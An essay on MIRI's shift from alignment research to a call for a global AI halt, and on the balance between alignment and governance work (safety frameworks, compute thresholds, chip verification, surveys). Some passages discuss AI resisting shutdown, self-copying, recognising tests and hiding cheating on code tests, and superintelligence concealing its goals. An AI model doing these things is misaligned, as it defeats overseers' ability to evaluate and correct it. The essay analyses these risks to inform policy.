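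By 2017, according to MIRI's history, its leaders had grown more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added projects that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that this effort had "largely failed". MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around then.

MIRI didn't turn to policy straight away. In September 2021 Yudkowsky still said that "we have a technical problem", because he thought little coordination was even remotely plausible. The following April, one reader estimated a more than 50% chance that policy would work if people tried it seriously. Yudkowsky suggested that such optimists first win a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought that would be much easier than stopping AI.

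So for about two years MIRI's leaders had little hope for either approach. Their pessimism about alignment explains why they were looking for something else to do, but not why they chose policy in 2023.

### The call for a halt

In March 2023, a week after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He pointed out that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas to its current abilities, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. He wanted governments to agree to stop all large training runs indefinitely, with no exception for militaries, and to track every advanced chip sold. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy a large computing cluster with an air strike if a country outside the agreement built one.

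That autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was that AI would match people across most tasks in nine years. If making AI safe takes 30 years, a halt would have to last about 21 years. Both figures are guesses, but they show why MIRI had little interest in short pauses.

The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, according to Harlan Stewart of MIRI, and prompted questions at a White House briefing. In December, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios. The majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom. In his written statement, Bourgon said that alignment was probably solvable but might take several generations of research.

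This reception surprised MIRI's leaders, who had expected policymakers and the public to be much less willing to listen. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update called the change in public discussion "a glimmer of hope". MIRI reasoned that alignment research was moving far too slowly to succeed unless researchers got more time, which only governments acting together could give them. *Quick Thoughts on A.I. Governance* similarly argues that pessimists like Yudkowsky are complaining about governance problems when they say that there is too little time and no way to get developers to apply what alignment researchers discover.

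MIRI thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Yudkowsky later put it more bluntly: "There is just nothing else left."

One staff member dissented in the announcement itself, saying that MIRI was better at research than at politics, and that over the next one to three years it would achieve more by persuading the AI companies' decision-makers than by hoping for substantial regulation. This objection doesn't depend on optimism about alignment, since MIRI could be right about what the world needs and still be poorly suited to provide it.

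### Saying it plainly

By 2024, much of the safety community had learned to talk to officials about biological weapons and leave superintelligence for later, but MIRI chose to lead with superintelligence. Its May 2024 communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to a useless compromise unless politicians understood that their own children were at risk. Because plenty of other organisations were already being diplomatic and saving up credibility, MIRI rejected advice to do the same.

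More modestly, MIRI also asked governments and companies to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development if they later decided to. A politician who doubts that superintelligence is near could support this request.

A new Technical Governance Team, which started with two people in 2024, worked on what a halt would involve. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers four futures: governments regulate lightly, the United States races to build and control advanced AI, countries sabotage one another's projects, or countries build an off switch and then agree on a halt. The team judged that only the last avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances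 but let people keep using today's AI.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states their central claim, which they limit to superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* repeats much of the reasoning. Developers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the resulting model talks like a person, and nobody knows what most of the numbers do. Engineers usually learn to control a new kind of machine through trial and error, but the first serious error with a superintelligence could kill everyone, because the machine might hide its goals until nobody can stop it.

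The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reports that journalists' reactions were polarised and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book offered almost no empirical evidence. They have a stake in the dispute because critics tell them their own company's work will destroy the world.

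A reader of the communications strategy had made a similar complaint a year earlier. The reader argued that MIRI was confident about the eventual outcome but rarely made predictions that people could check before then, and that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, not a company to train a huge neural network. Someone replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. A third participant pointed out that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070, which people can check before 2100.

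MIRI's record weakens its claim to near-certainty, but its case for a halt requires much less certainty than that. The critic put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, while some at MIRI put it above 80% without a global pause. Another reader compared AI to a flight worth 10 units to a passenger, with death counting as a loss of 1,000. The flight is worth taking only if the chance of dying is below about 1%. By that standard, 20% is also far too high, but the calculation assumes that a halt would be safe. People who expect a halt to fail, or AI to save many lives, will use different numbers.

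### What MIRI does now

MIRI still supports a little alignment research, but most of its "research" budget now pays for governance work. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. Its fundraiser at the end of 2025 raised just over $1.8 million plus a $1.6 million matching grant, well short of the $6 million target.

MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces a daily news service that covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for one subject will stay for the others. The governance team had six papers accepted at a machine learning workshop in Seoul. MIRI also published a call in The Hill, a political newspaper, for the United States to lead a global halt, and compiled statements from China that suggest an interest in international rules.

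### Which premises changed

In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky had written that halting a technology tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy, one that fails if a single party refuses. He now wants exactly such a halt. Comparing his earlier views with what he and MIRI have said since 2023 shows that he kept the most frightening premise and gave up several others:

| Question | 2008 | Since 2023 |
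|---|---|---|
| What could one hostile superintelligence do? | Kill everyone | Kill everyone |
| Can researchers solve alignment first? | Extremely hard, but one good project might | Not in the time available |
| Can governments control the hardware? | Hardly, because computers are everywhere | Yes, because training needs expensive, specialised chips |
| Who must agree to a halt? | Everyone | The great powers, who can force the rest |
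| Could people make themselves smarter before they build AI? | Probably too slow to rely on | The better route, if a halt allows enough time |

The fourth row matters most politically because a halt no longer needs everyone's consent if a coalition is strong enough to impose it. Yudkowsky cites the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other, but they cooperated on many points of that effort because neither expected to do well out of a nuclear war.

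The nuclear precedent shows that enemies can cooperate out of fear, but nine countries have nuclear weapons today. If one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a ban that worked only as well as the nuclear one would have failed. Enforcement could also start a war. Yudkowsky would be prepared to strike an illegal data centre in North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, and he doubts that it would retaliate with them. A halt would probably also get harder to enforce every year, since better methods reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs. He allowed for this in 2023 by proposing a computing limit that falls over time, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

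In 2008 Yudkowsky feared that biology would take too long and regulators would refuse experiments on people, so he thought it reckless to put off AI safety work in the hope that smarter humans would do it better. He and Soares now believe that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance people first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Some readers of the strategy update replied that an enhanced human might be dangerous too, and that such enhancement was many decades away, in which case 21 years would not be nearly enough.

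Some evidence suggests that a halt has become easier to imagine. Yudkowsky says he told politicians who wanted a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from abroad. They later added a ban on exporting the chips to countries without similar rules. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI. That autumn, MIRI noted calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. None of this commits anyone to stop, but Yudkowsky would hardly have expected it in 2021.

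### Governance first because alignment is easier than feared

In June 2024 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, gave several reasons for the change of priority: much alignment research also makes AI more capable, people outside the leading companies can't study the newest models properly, and a company may ignore a safeguard that slows it down. A supporter added that alignment had proved harder than expected.

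Another participant asked what the evidence for that was. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had argued that a robot told to fetch the coffee would resist being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off. The language models of 2024 could pursue goals when asked and explain what being shut down would mean, yet they didn't resist shutdown by default. They also usually did what people intended, rather than following the literal wording of a request to a disastrous result. This participant thought alignment looked much easier than it had in 2015.

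Others thought the comparison was unfair because these models could barely pursue a goal without constant prompting, so the old arguments wouldn't have predicted that they would resist shutdown. One reader doubted that a model understood shutdown if it could only write persuasive pleas against it, and would have been more impressed by one that secretly started copies of itself. The optimist replied that people could obviously get a model to resist by asking it to, and that the important question was whether it was hard to build a useful model that didn't resist.

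Somebody then pointed out that both sides had given reasons for putting governance first. The optimist agreed, but thought the two sides' reasons supported different laws. If alignment is very difficult, governments need ways to delay AI until researchers are reasonably confident in it. If alignment is easy, governments should worry more about criminals using AI and about AI making a catastrophic war more likely.

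The second kind of work has grown. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) argues for expanding well beyond traditional AI safety to subjects such as AI persuasion and the concentration of human power. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asks for $3.9 million, partly to work on preventing coups that use AI. Success in alignment could make such coups easier, because a general with obedient machines would not need soldiers to cooperate.

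Even if alignment is easy, governance comes first only if somebody will do the technical work anyway and extra people could do something useful about coups and wars. The first condition is plausible, since companies want products that obey, but Muehlhauser's old difficulty in finding good policy goals applies to the second.

The two groups could also oppose each other. MIRI's treaty would put the most important chips under international supervision, backed by force. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved and fears concentrated power might object that the treaty would itself concentrate power. Both groups favor governance and could agree on some measures, such as whistleblower protection, but they disagree greatly about what governments should do.

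### The case for keeping technical work first

A law requiring developers to make superhuman AI safe achieves little if nobody knows how to do it or how to check. The same problem arises in deciding when to end a halt, and MIRI conceded in its strategy update that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to continue. Readers of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wondered why an institute that wanted a pause would stop sponsoring the research that the pause was meant to allow time for.

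A halt could also leave people worse off. One reader of Yudkowsky's TIME article refused to sign any of the public letters, arguing that only the most ethical developers would obey an unenforced agreement, and that they were the most likely to build aligned AI. If chips and methods kept improving during a pause, AI capabilities might jump suddenly when it ended, leaving developers little chance to learn from intermediate systems. Some people also feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but discourage others from doing technical research.

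Another argument is that AI could do much of the alignment research itself. On the figures from 2023, researchers needed 30 years and had nine. If AI made alignment research ten times as fast, they would need only three. But the same systems can also speed up capabilities research. If that also went ten times as fast, the nine years would shrink to less than one, and alignment would still need more than three times as long as it had. Alignment would be finished in time only if AI sped it up by more than about 3.3 times as much as capabilities research. A company could do this by assigning most of its machine researchers to safety, but its competitors would then have an advantage, which is again a governance problem.

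These objections apply most strongly to an institute that gives up research altogether, and least to a division of labour in which some people work to gain time and others use it for research. They also assume that developers will adopt what researchers find. The 2024 forum post expresses doubt about this, for much the same reason that racing teams in the 2013 model skimp on precautions.

### How alignment was going in 2026

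Some people with strong commercial reasons to sound reassuring about AI warned of its dangers instead. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Some people saw these warnings as marketing by a company about to sell its shares, but others with no stake in Anthropic gave similar estimates.

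Paul Christiano's view is more telling because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment. He responded by joining OpenAI's board and its safety committee, where he could press for better alignment and influence how the company is run.

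These warnings are mostly about future systems, and the behaviour of existing ones is mixed. Models still follow most everyday instructions well, as the optimist of 2024 said, but they now act for much longer without supervision, which makes the old arguments easier to test. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI mentioned "a series of rogue AI incidents" among the events that had prompted worldwide discussion of AI.

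Yudkowsky writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the latest models can usually tell when someone is testing them and may hide misconduct. For example, a model might write code that cheats on a programming test and then clean up the evidence. Yudkowsky is arguing for a ban and has no reason to play this down, but this behaviour weakens the optimist's case, which rested on how well models behave when people watch them. If a model can recognise a test, passing it is weaker evidence of what the model would do in a situation it believed was real.

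## Technical work done for the sake of governance

Models that can recognise a test are a problem for lawmakers as well as alignment researchers, because a rule about dangerous models needs a method for telling which models are dangerous. Scientists and engineers are needed to develop that method, but their work provides evidence for someone else's decision and doesn't itself make any model safer.

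*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) named this work technical AI governance and defined it as technical analysis and tools that support good governance. Such work can show officials where they need a rule, for instance by tracking how realistic AI-generated video has become. It can also help them choose between rules and enforce the one they choose. The paper distinguishes the field from alignment by excluding work that directly makes AI systems safer. Under this definition, training a model to refuse to help with a weapon is alignment work, while measuring how much the model *could* help is technical governance.

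"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" lists problems ranging from reliable tests of models to tamper-proof chips, without claiming that all of them are solvable. Later work has made some of the tools more practical, but has also shown that several of the problems are harder than they looked.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Company safety frameworks, like the plans promised at Seoul, turn test results into obligations. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and GovAI counts eleven other companies that have followed. One test of the model Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card, shows how this works:

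1. Anthropic's policy set a threshold. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Staff turned the threshold into numbers. They judged that the risk would stay acceptable if the model improved people's scores on a planning task by a factor of 2.8 or less, and would be significantly higher at a factor of 5.
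3. Groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed.
4. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as a factor of 2.53.
5. Anthropic concluded that this was too close to rule out the need for stronger protections. It released the model in May 2025 with separate AI systems that block dangerous answers, and with tighter security against theft.

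Anthropic activated the protections even though the trial result was below 2.8. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's policy required them unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The trial was also not the only reason for the decision. According to the report, Anthropic had decided after its previous model to protect the next one this way, whether or not it had established the need.

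Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points, so the factor could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 at the extremes of those ranges. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, so the trial couldn't have produced a factor of 5. Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern, but on one long virology task it scored above the level Anthropic had set as a sign of danger.

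Still, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven companies and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

Tests have become harder to interpret since then. Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use the results to argue that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

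Lawmakers have nevertheless built on these frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all call for safety plans from large developers. A company can therefore use a test it designed for itself to help meet a legal duty.

A threshold can also turn out to require very little. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the company judged that its newest model hadn't crossed it, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. It later redefined the threshold as AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

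It is unclear what followed from that. According to GovAI's account of the February policy, Anthropic commits at this threshold only to pursuing nonbinding goals from its own safety roadmap. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company then postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Dario Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. The company might have done the same without any threshold.

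### Tests that reassure too much

Reich's worry that people would mistake government tests for a safety certificate is well founded. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask whether company tests capture a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons. Anthropic itself calls written plans a much weaker proxy for real attacks, which also require laboratory skill, materials and persistence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes.

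The United States now asks companies to submit their most advanced models for review before release, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards are confidential and that nobody has to publish the results. The public therefore can't tell what it means when a company announces that the government has reviewed its model.

Defenders of testing can reply that an imperfect test is still useful if an unclear result counts against the developer. Opus 4, for example, got stronger protections although nobody had shown it was dangerous. Abandoning the tests would leave officials with even less evidence.

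This is a good reply as long as the company can afford the protections. Anthropic says it could afford the ones it added in 2025, but that protections for more capable models may be impossible without collective action. GovAI notes that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold requiring expensive protections. Holden Karnofsky, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

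Outside review of companies' risk assessments would help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but disagreed about an early-warning threshold, which it found the models had plausibly already crossed. METR could publish that disagreement, though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that redactions in a related METR report make it harder to check, but defends them because the details could help competitors go faster. Amodei has since proposed making independent testing mandatory and letting regulators block training as well as release.

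### Counting computing power

Before anyone has tested a model, regulators can decide whether it needs attention by looking at the computing power used to train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using this measure: large training runs need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, governments can restrict access to the chips, and people can count the operations.

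A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for every fragment of text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so the developer would have to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The model would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's revoked order.

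Fixed thresholds go out of date in two opposite ways. Ansari reports that the computing power behind the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that at first covers only the largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. But as methods improve, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold solves the first problem but makes the second worse.

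The laws also don't count the computing power a model uses after training to produce answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations may need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. That would put the model far below the European threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and computation per answer. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of the training computation and a hundred times the computation per answer would get the same score. But customers decide how long a model works on their problems, so a regulator can't know the computation per answer in advance.

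*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. Computing power seems a reasonable first filter for deciding which developers must run tests, but a much less reasonable measure of danger. Even the filter depends on developers reporting their computing power honestly. Ansari found no independent technical check on their figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

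### Finding the chips

A treaty between rivals can't depend on honest reporting, so it needs verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, monitoring the chips that inspectors know about, and finding hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

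Inspectors could monitor known chips with cameras and power meters, and repeat part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the declared result. Some of these methods are close to ready. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

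*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from a framework that nuclear inspectors use and groups the more promising verification methods into six layers. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspections work best for a complete halt, since it is much easier to confirm that a machine is off than to determine what it is computing. Countries that want to keep using their data centres for permitted work will need more of the unfinished tools.

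Hidden chips are the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines their description of what is visible from outside with a rough calculation of how long each facility would need for a forbidden training run. The calculation assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

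| Hidden H100 chips | Visible cooling equipment | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large plant, unusual for the size of the building | 3 days | 1 month |
| 1,000 | Like that of a hotel or hospital | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100 | Like ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years |

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A facility that looks like a hotel in satellite images could exceed that limit in a month. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They add that the satellite finding comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better, especially with help from whistleblowers. A government that deliberately hid its chips might conceal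 a much larger facility.

### Whether the division was artificial

This work could suggest that the division between alignment and governance was artificial from the start. *Advanced AI Governance* includes the difficulty of alignment among the subjects that governance research should map, as Dafoe's agenda did in 2018. Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped to build Britain's AI taskforce, both helped write the open-problems paper. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support both "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

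The argument against this work is that it has produced another set of specialists without making progress on the main technical problem. Ansari complains that people who write about governing hardware rarely examine the engineering, and that hardware engineers rarely think about governance. Someone has to learn both subjects, and that person is usually not working on how to align a superhuman system. Reuel and colleagues also warn that solving every problem on their list would not solve governance, let alone alignment.

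Company practice supports this second view. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also says that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on keeping models isolated during training. A safety review can stop a release, but fixing the model still takes technical work.

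Technical alignment and governance share many skills despite their separate labels, but they address different problems. Even if inspectors found every chip in the world, regulators would still struggle to know when to end a halt, a difficulty MIRI conceded. A test that models couldn't recognise as a test would help. Building one would be both alignment research and technical governance, but nobody has done it yet.

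## What surveys, staffing counts and grants show about the balance

Some work belongs to both alignment and governance, which makes it hard to measure how much of each the safety community does. People have estimated the balance by asking researchers what worries them, counting staff and adding up grants. The results are imprecise, but they are better evidence than the impressions of insiders, who have often misjudged what their colleagues think.

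### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, put two questions to about 117 people working on the long-term risks of AI, and 44 of them (about 38%) replied. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would do so because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

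Neither question mentions governance, but the difference between a person's two answers is informative about it. Someone who gives a much higher answer to the second question expects AI to go wrong in many cases where more research wouldn't have helped. Some respondents explained their answers:

| Too little research | AI not doing what was intended | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | Technical research is necessary, but the world needs a much broader effort |
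| 26% | 66% | Developers may apply a solution badly, competition may punish those who use it, or there may be no solution |
| 15% | 30% | The people who build the AI may not follow the researchers' blueprint |
| 10% | 5% | A huge technical effort might also fix failures of coordination |

The respondent in the first row saw at least a 70% chance of a bad outcome that technical research alone couldn't prevent. Most people's answers were closer together. The averages were about 30% and 40%, so the typical respondent seems to have thought that enough research would remove much of the danger.

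To illustrate how much research would be "enough", Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, copied into computers, who work together for what feels to them like 200 years before anyone builds general AI. That is two million years of work, which would have taken the roughly 300 technical researchers of 2022 nearly 7,000 years. One respondent thought that a civilisation willing to make such an effort would also be willing to pause AI development. Respondents who gave a high answer to the research question may therefore have wanted more time as much as more researchers, and governance is the usual way to get more time.

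Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy research, 11 (58%) put it that high. No respondent named DeepMind as an employer, so the survey may have missed one of the largest safety teams.

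Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) had a larger sample. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among the ways it could have happened. The options were a quick takeover by a single hostile AI, which people remembered from Bostrom's book; the slow and sudden failures in Christiano's essay; a war that AI made possible; deliberate misuse; and "other".

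The five named scenarios had median probabilities between 10% and 12.5%, while "other" had 20%. The typical respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined 50%, so even people who had chosen to work on AI risk attributed half the risk to other scenarios. Respondents disagreed widely, with at least one giving 70% or more to each scenario, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

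In the same survey, 69% said they had become less worried about the single hostile AI since they entered the field. This fits the shift away from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's early picture, but it relies on people's memories of their earlier views. The probabilities also had to add up to 100%, so a person who learned about a new danger would have to lower the old one's share even if it seemed as likely as before.

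One reader tried to derive priorities from the results by matching each scenario with a kind of work that would prevent it, and concluded that improving cooperation was about half as important as solving the hardest version of alignment. Sam Clarke doubted that the survey could support this conclusion, because better cooperation would probably make both war and misalignment less likely. Any survey that asks only about dangers has this problem, since a respondent might be certain that misaligned AI will cause the catastrophe and still think a treaty is the best way to stop it.

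### Surveys since 2024

More recent surveys have covered remedies as well as dangers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts, who were most enthusiastic about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests of models and governance research. They evidently didn't see technical alignment and governance as competing, but 17 people are too few to measure how opinion is split.

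AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a larger survey from the same year. About 125 alignment researchers took part after seeing posts on two online forums, and AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. The invitation was open, so there is no way to calculate a response rate. The respondents were fairly new to the subject, with only about 40% involved for two years or more.

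These researchers generally didn't think the field was on course to solve alignment, and roughly two thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Most people who had chosen technical work therefore also wanted something only companies or governments could provide. AE Studio treats the pessimism as a reason to fund neglected technical approaches, which it wants to work on itself. The same answers could equally support spending more on governance. The survey can't show which is the better use of money, because respondents rated only technical research directions.

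*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical research. It was designed to cover only technical work, so its ratings can help readers choose among those areas but not compare them with a law or a treaty.

The survey most directly relevant to the balance took place in February 2026, before an invitation-only Summit on Existential Security. Leaders and prominent thinkers from the community answered, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organisers also asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

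Respondents thought the danger most in need of extra resources was people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. A takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. The negative score came almost entirely from people who expected general AI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards adding resources. This split fits Dafoe's rule that people who expect a sudden leap soon should concentrate on alignment.

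The organisers also asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three of 14. Advocacy and policy came first, followed by pressure on companies and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21% would have chosen each field.

The leaders could still have considered technical research important. Someone who thinks it should get 55% of all resources and now gets 60% will ask for less of it, even if they consider it the most important field. A critic added that some people probably assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one field means less for another, while others imagined every field growing.

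The same critic objected that the guests came mostly from one part of the community and represented perhaps 30% of its thinking. Prominent people had also circulated essays beforehand about the danger of humans seizing power. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays, which were popular with the guests anyway. Another reader listed five schools of thought that the summit might have neglected, including those of MIRI and campaigners for a pause. One attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented.

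*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, uses the summit survey to argue for more advocacy. It cites an estimate that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher, and admits having a stake in the answer. The author also complains that too much governance work still consists of writing papers for people who already agree.

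The essay also quotes estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of political will. He put it at about 45% if only a few people at each company work seriously on safety, and at 7% under a strong international agreement that slows development. He has since raised the 7% figure to about 19%. These estimates come closer than any of the surveys to measuring the value of governance, but they are one person's, and part of the agreement's benefit comes from giving technical researchers more time.

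These surveys cannot show how opinion changed, because none of them repeated an earlier survey's question with a similar group. Bensinger described his survey as a one-off, and Clarke and colleagues said they would do many things differently if they ran theirs again. The leaders surveyed in 2026 seem keener on policy than the researchers surveyed in 2021, but they are a different group and were asked different questions.

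### Counting the staff

Stephen McAleese has made the best-known estimates of the field's size. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety and 100 on non-technical work. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he listed organisations and guessed how many staff at each worked on AI safety. He estimated a total of 620 technical and 489 non-technical full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). The non-technical share had apparently risen from 25% to 44% in three years.

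The direction of the change is believable, since the British and American institutes and the European AI Office all opened during those years. Its size depends heavily on whom McAleese counted. The largest entry on the non-technical list, with 50 people, is the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. Many of its officials probably work there for reasons other than fear of a catastrophe, so they may not belong to the safety community.

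The list also counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Someone who worked there pointed out that the centre covers many subjects and that perhaps a quarter of its work was about the risks of transformative AI. McAleese agreed that he could lower the figure.

On the technical side, he counted 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. In late 2026, Anthropic moved over 100 additional employees to safety projects, more than the 90 people he had counted at all four companies. The table shows how the 2025 result changes under different rules. The last row adds 200 company staff only as an illustration.

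| Rule | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 620 | 489 | 44% |
| Without the European AI Office and three quarters of the Cambridge centre | 620 | 420 | 40% |
| Also without advocacy groups | 620 | 341 | 35% |
| Also with 200 more technical staff at AI companies | 820 | 341 | 29% |

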